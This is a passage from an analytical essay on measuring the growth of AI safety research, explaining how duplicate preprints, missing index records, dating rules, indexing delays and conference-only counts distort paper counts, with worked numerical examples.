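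If an index never merges versions, the number of records per paper rises as preprints become more common. Lin, Yu and colleagues cite a study in which 23% of papers at leading computer-science conferences in 2017 were also on arXiv. In *The Double Bind*, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher put the 2025 rate for language research at 52% for more elite institutions and 36% for others.

If each conference paper has one record and those on arXiv have a second, the average would have risen from 1.23 to between 1.36 and 1.52 records per paper. Measured growth would be 11% to 24% too high. This is a rough estimate because the two studies cover different conferences.

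Duplicate preprints can make measured growth at most twice the true growth, which would happen if no paper had a second record at the start and every paper had one at the end. They therefore can't explain most of a tenfold or twentyfold increase. They matter even less for safety's share of all papers, provided that safety researchers post preprints about as often as everyone else.

Missing preprints can distort measured growth more than duplicates do. In a post to an OpenAlex user group, Miura (2025) reported that about 24% of arXiv's computer-science papers were missing from OpenAlex, mostly from 2007 to 2021. Miura suspects this is because arXiv didn't begin assigning DOIs until later. The proportion missing from those years must be above 24%, so if recent years are nearly complete, a count of OpenAlex's arXiv records would exaggerate growth since that period by at least 32% (1 ÷ 0.76 =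 1.32). ETO also takes data directly from arXiv, which should protect it from most of this error.

### Which year a paper belongs to

Riedel and Deibel's TAI database dates a preprint by its first appearance, then moves it to the year of formal publication. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory, was available by 2017 but counts as a 2020 paper because a journal published it that year. Each move shifts a paper from an earlier year's total to a later one's. The latest year's total includes both newly published papers and new preprints that haven't been formally published yet.

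In an invented example, researchers post 100 preprints a year on a topic through 2022 and 300 a year from 2023. Every paper appears at a conference the year after its preprint.

| Dating rule | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest year | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Conference year | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| TAI database's rule, counted at the end of 2023 | 100 | 400 | Not yet known |
| TAI database's rule, counted at the end of 2024 | 100 | 100 | 600 |

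The jump comes in 2023 under the earliest-year rule and in 2024 under the conference-year rule. Under the TAI database's rule, the jump appears in 2023 in one edition and in 2024 in the next, and the count for the latest year is too high in both editions.

Something similar may have happened in the real counts. ETO, which uses the earliest year, reported an especially large increase in safety articles in 2023. The LessWrong tracker and *Whose Safety?* count conference papers, and both found that the number more than tripled in 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a project it prompted could easily have reached arXiv in 2023 and a conference in 2024. The definitions and corpora also differ, so dating may not be the whole explanation, but these figures don't show that conference researchers took up safety a year later than everyone else.

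Journal articles can also have ambiguous dates, because many appear online before the journal assigns them to an issue. Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, compared 5.9 million articles and reviews in OpenAlex and Web of Science. The publication year differed for 8.1% of them. In about four-fifths of these cases, the Web of Science year was exactly one year later, usually because Web of Science used the year of the issue while OpenAlex used the year of first publication. Neither database was consistent, so researchers can't correct the difference by shifting one series by a fixed amount.

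The earliest-year rule also has a weakness, because the stage at which some authors post preprints has changed. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 computing researchers, many of whom said they now posted preprints earlier. One used to post after a conference accepted a paper but now posted around the time of submission.

Conference rules have encouraged this in language research. ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system for several of the field's main conferences, used to forbid authors from posting preprints under their names from one month before the deadline until review ended. Since February 2024, authors have been free to post them at any time.

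A switch to earlier posting can create a brief, false jump in the yearly count of papers. Suppose authors who used to post their papers in January, after acceptance, start posting them in October, on submission. The year of the switch then includes two sets of papers, one from January and one from October. The next year has only one set, so the count falls even though nobody wrote fewer papers.

### Why the newest years look low

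Publishers take time to send records to an index, and the index takes time to process them. ETO's sources update anywhere from daily to quarterly. Because of these delays, ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be incomplete. Earlier years can also gain records.

Incomplete data can make steady growth look like a slowdown. Suppose a field grows 30% a year, publishing 1,000, 1,300, 1,690 and 2,197 papers in four successive years. If the index has 90% of the third year's papers and 70% of the fourth's, it will show 1,521 and 1,538 for those years. Growth will seem to fall from 30% to 17% and then to 1%. Missing papers of this kind could partly explain ETO's apparent decline in 2024, along with the loss of Web of Science.

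Reporting safety papers as a share of all indexed papers helps if they reach the index as quickly as other papers. They may reach it faster, since preprints usually become available before journal articles, and then the latest share would be too high. Leaving out the last two years is safer, but a reader in late 2026 would see nothing after 2024, and much of the growth in both conference counts has happened since then.

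A project that keeps dated copies of its data can compare the number of 2024 papers it had found by the end of 2025 with the number of 2023 papers it had found by the end of 2024. Each year's papers have then had the same amount of time to appear in the data. This works only if the sources and the speed of indexing stay about the same.

### Counting only conference papers

Conference proceedings avoid most of these problems. Each accepted paper appears once, with a final title and a fixed year, and the list is complete when the conference publishes it. The count for the latest year can still be incomplete if some conferences haven't taken place yet, but anyone can see which ones are missing.

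Counting only conference papers leaves out a lot of research. In the data from Lin, Yu and colleagues, about a third of the published preprints appeared at conferences and nearly half in journals. Conference papers made up about a quarter of all the preprints, published or not. The proportion is probably higher in machine learning, where researchers favour conferences, but a count limited to three conferences would still miss much of the field.

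A count that covers only leading venues can miss most of a field's preprints. In computer security, which overlaps with research on attacking AI systems, *TopVenues* (2026) examined 5,185 preprints from 2023 and found that only 330, or 6%, later appeared at the field's four leading venues. A count of arXiv preprints would also miss many papers, because only 29% of those venues' papers from 2024 and 2025 had a matching preprint. Both percentages could be somewhat low, since the comparison looked for similar titles and covered only arXiv's security category.

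Some people would leave out papers that never passed peer review. In the study by Lin, Yu and colleagues, the median unpublished preprint had one citation, compared with 10 for those that had been formally published, and 37% of the unpublished ones had none. But one of these, which introduced the training method ADADELTA, had more than 3,000. A count of proceedings also leaves out forum posts and reports that their authors never intended to submit anywhere.

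Conference rejections can affect the trend in paper counts as well as their level. If one conference rejects a paper and another accepts it a year later, the paper counts toward the later year. If conferences become more selective, the number of safety papers they publish could stop growing even as researchers write more.

If a project combined both sources by starting from the proceedings and adding preprints whose titles don't match any conference paper, it would count retitled papers twice. When the LessWrong tracker's team looked for the full texts of its 999 safety papers from 2026, it couldn't retrieve 45 from ICML because their titles had changed significantly between the initial and final versions.

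The missing texts didn't affect the tracker's total. But the team has suggested extending the project to arXiv. If all 45 papers had preprints under their old titles, matching by title alone would add 45 duplicates and raise the 2026 count by 4.5%. Comparing authors and abstracts as well would probably catch most of them, and someone could check the rest by hand.
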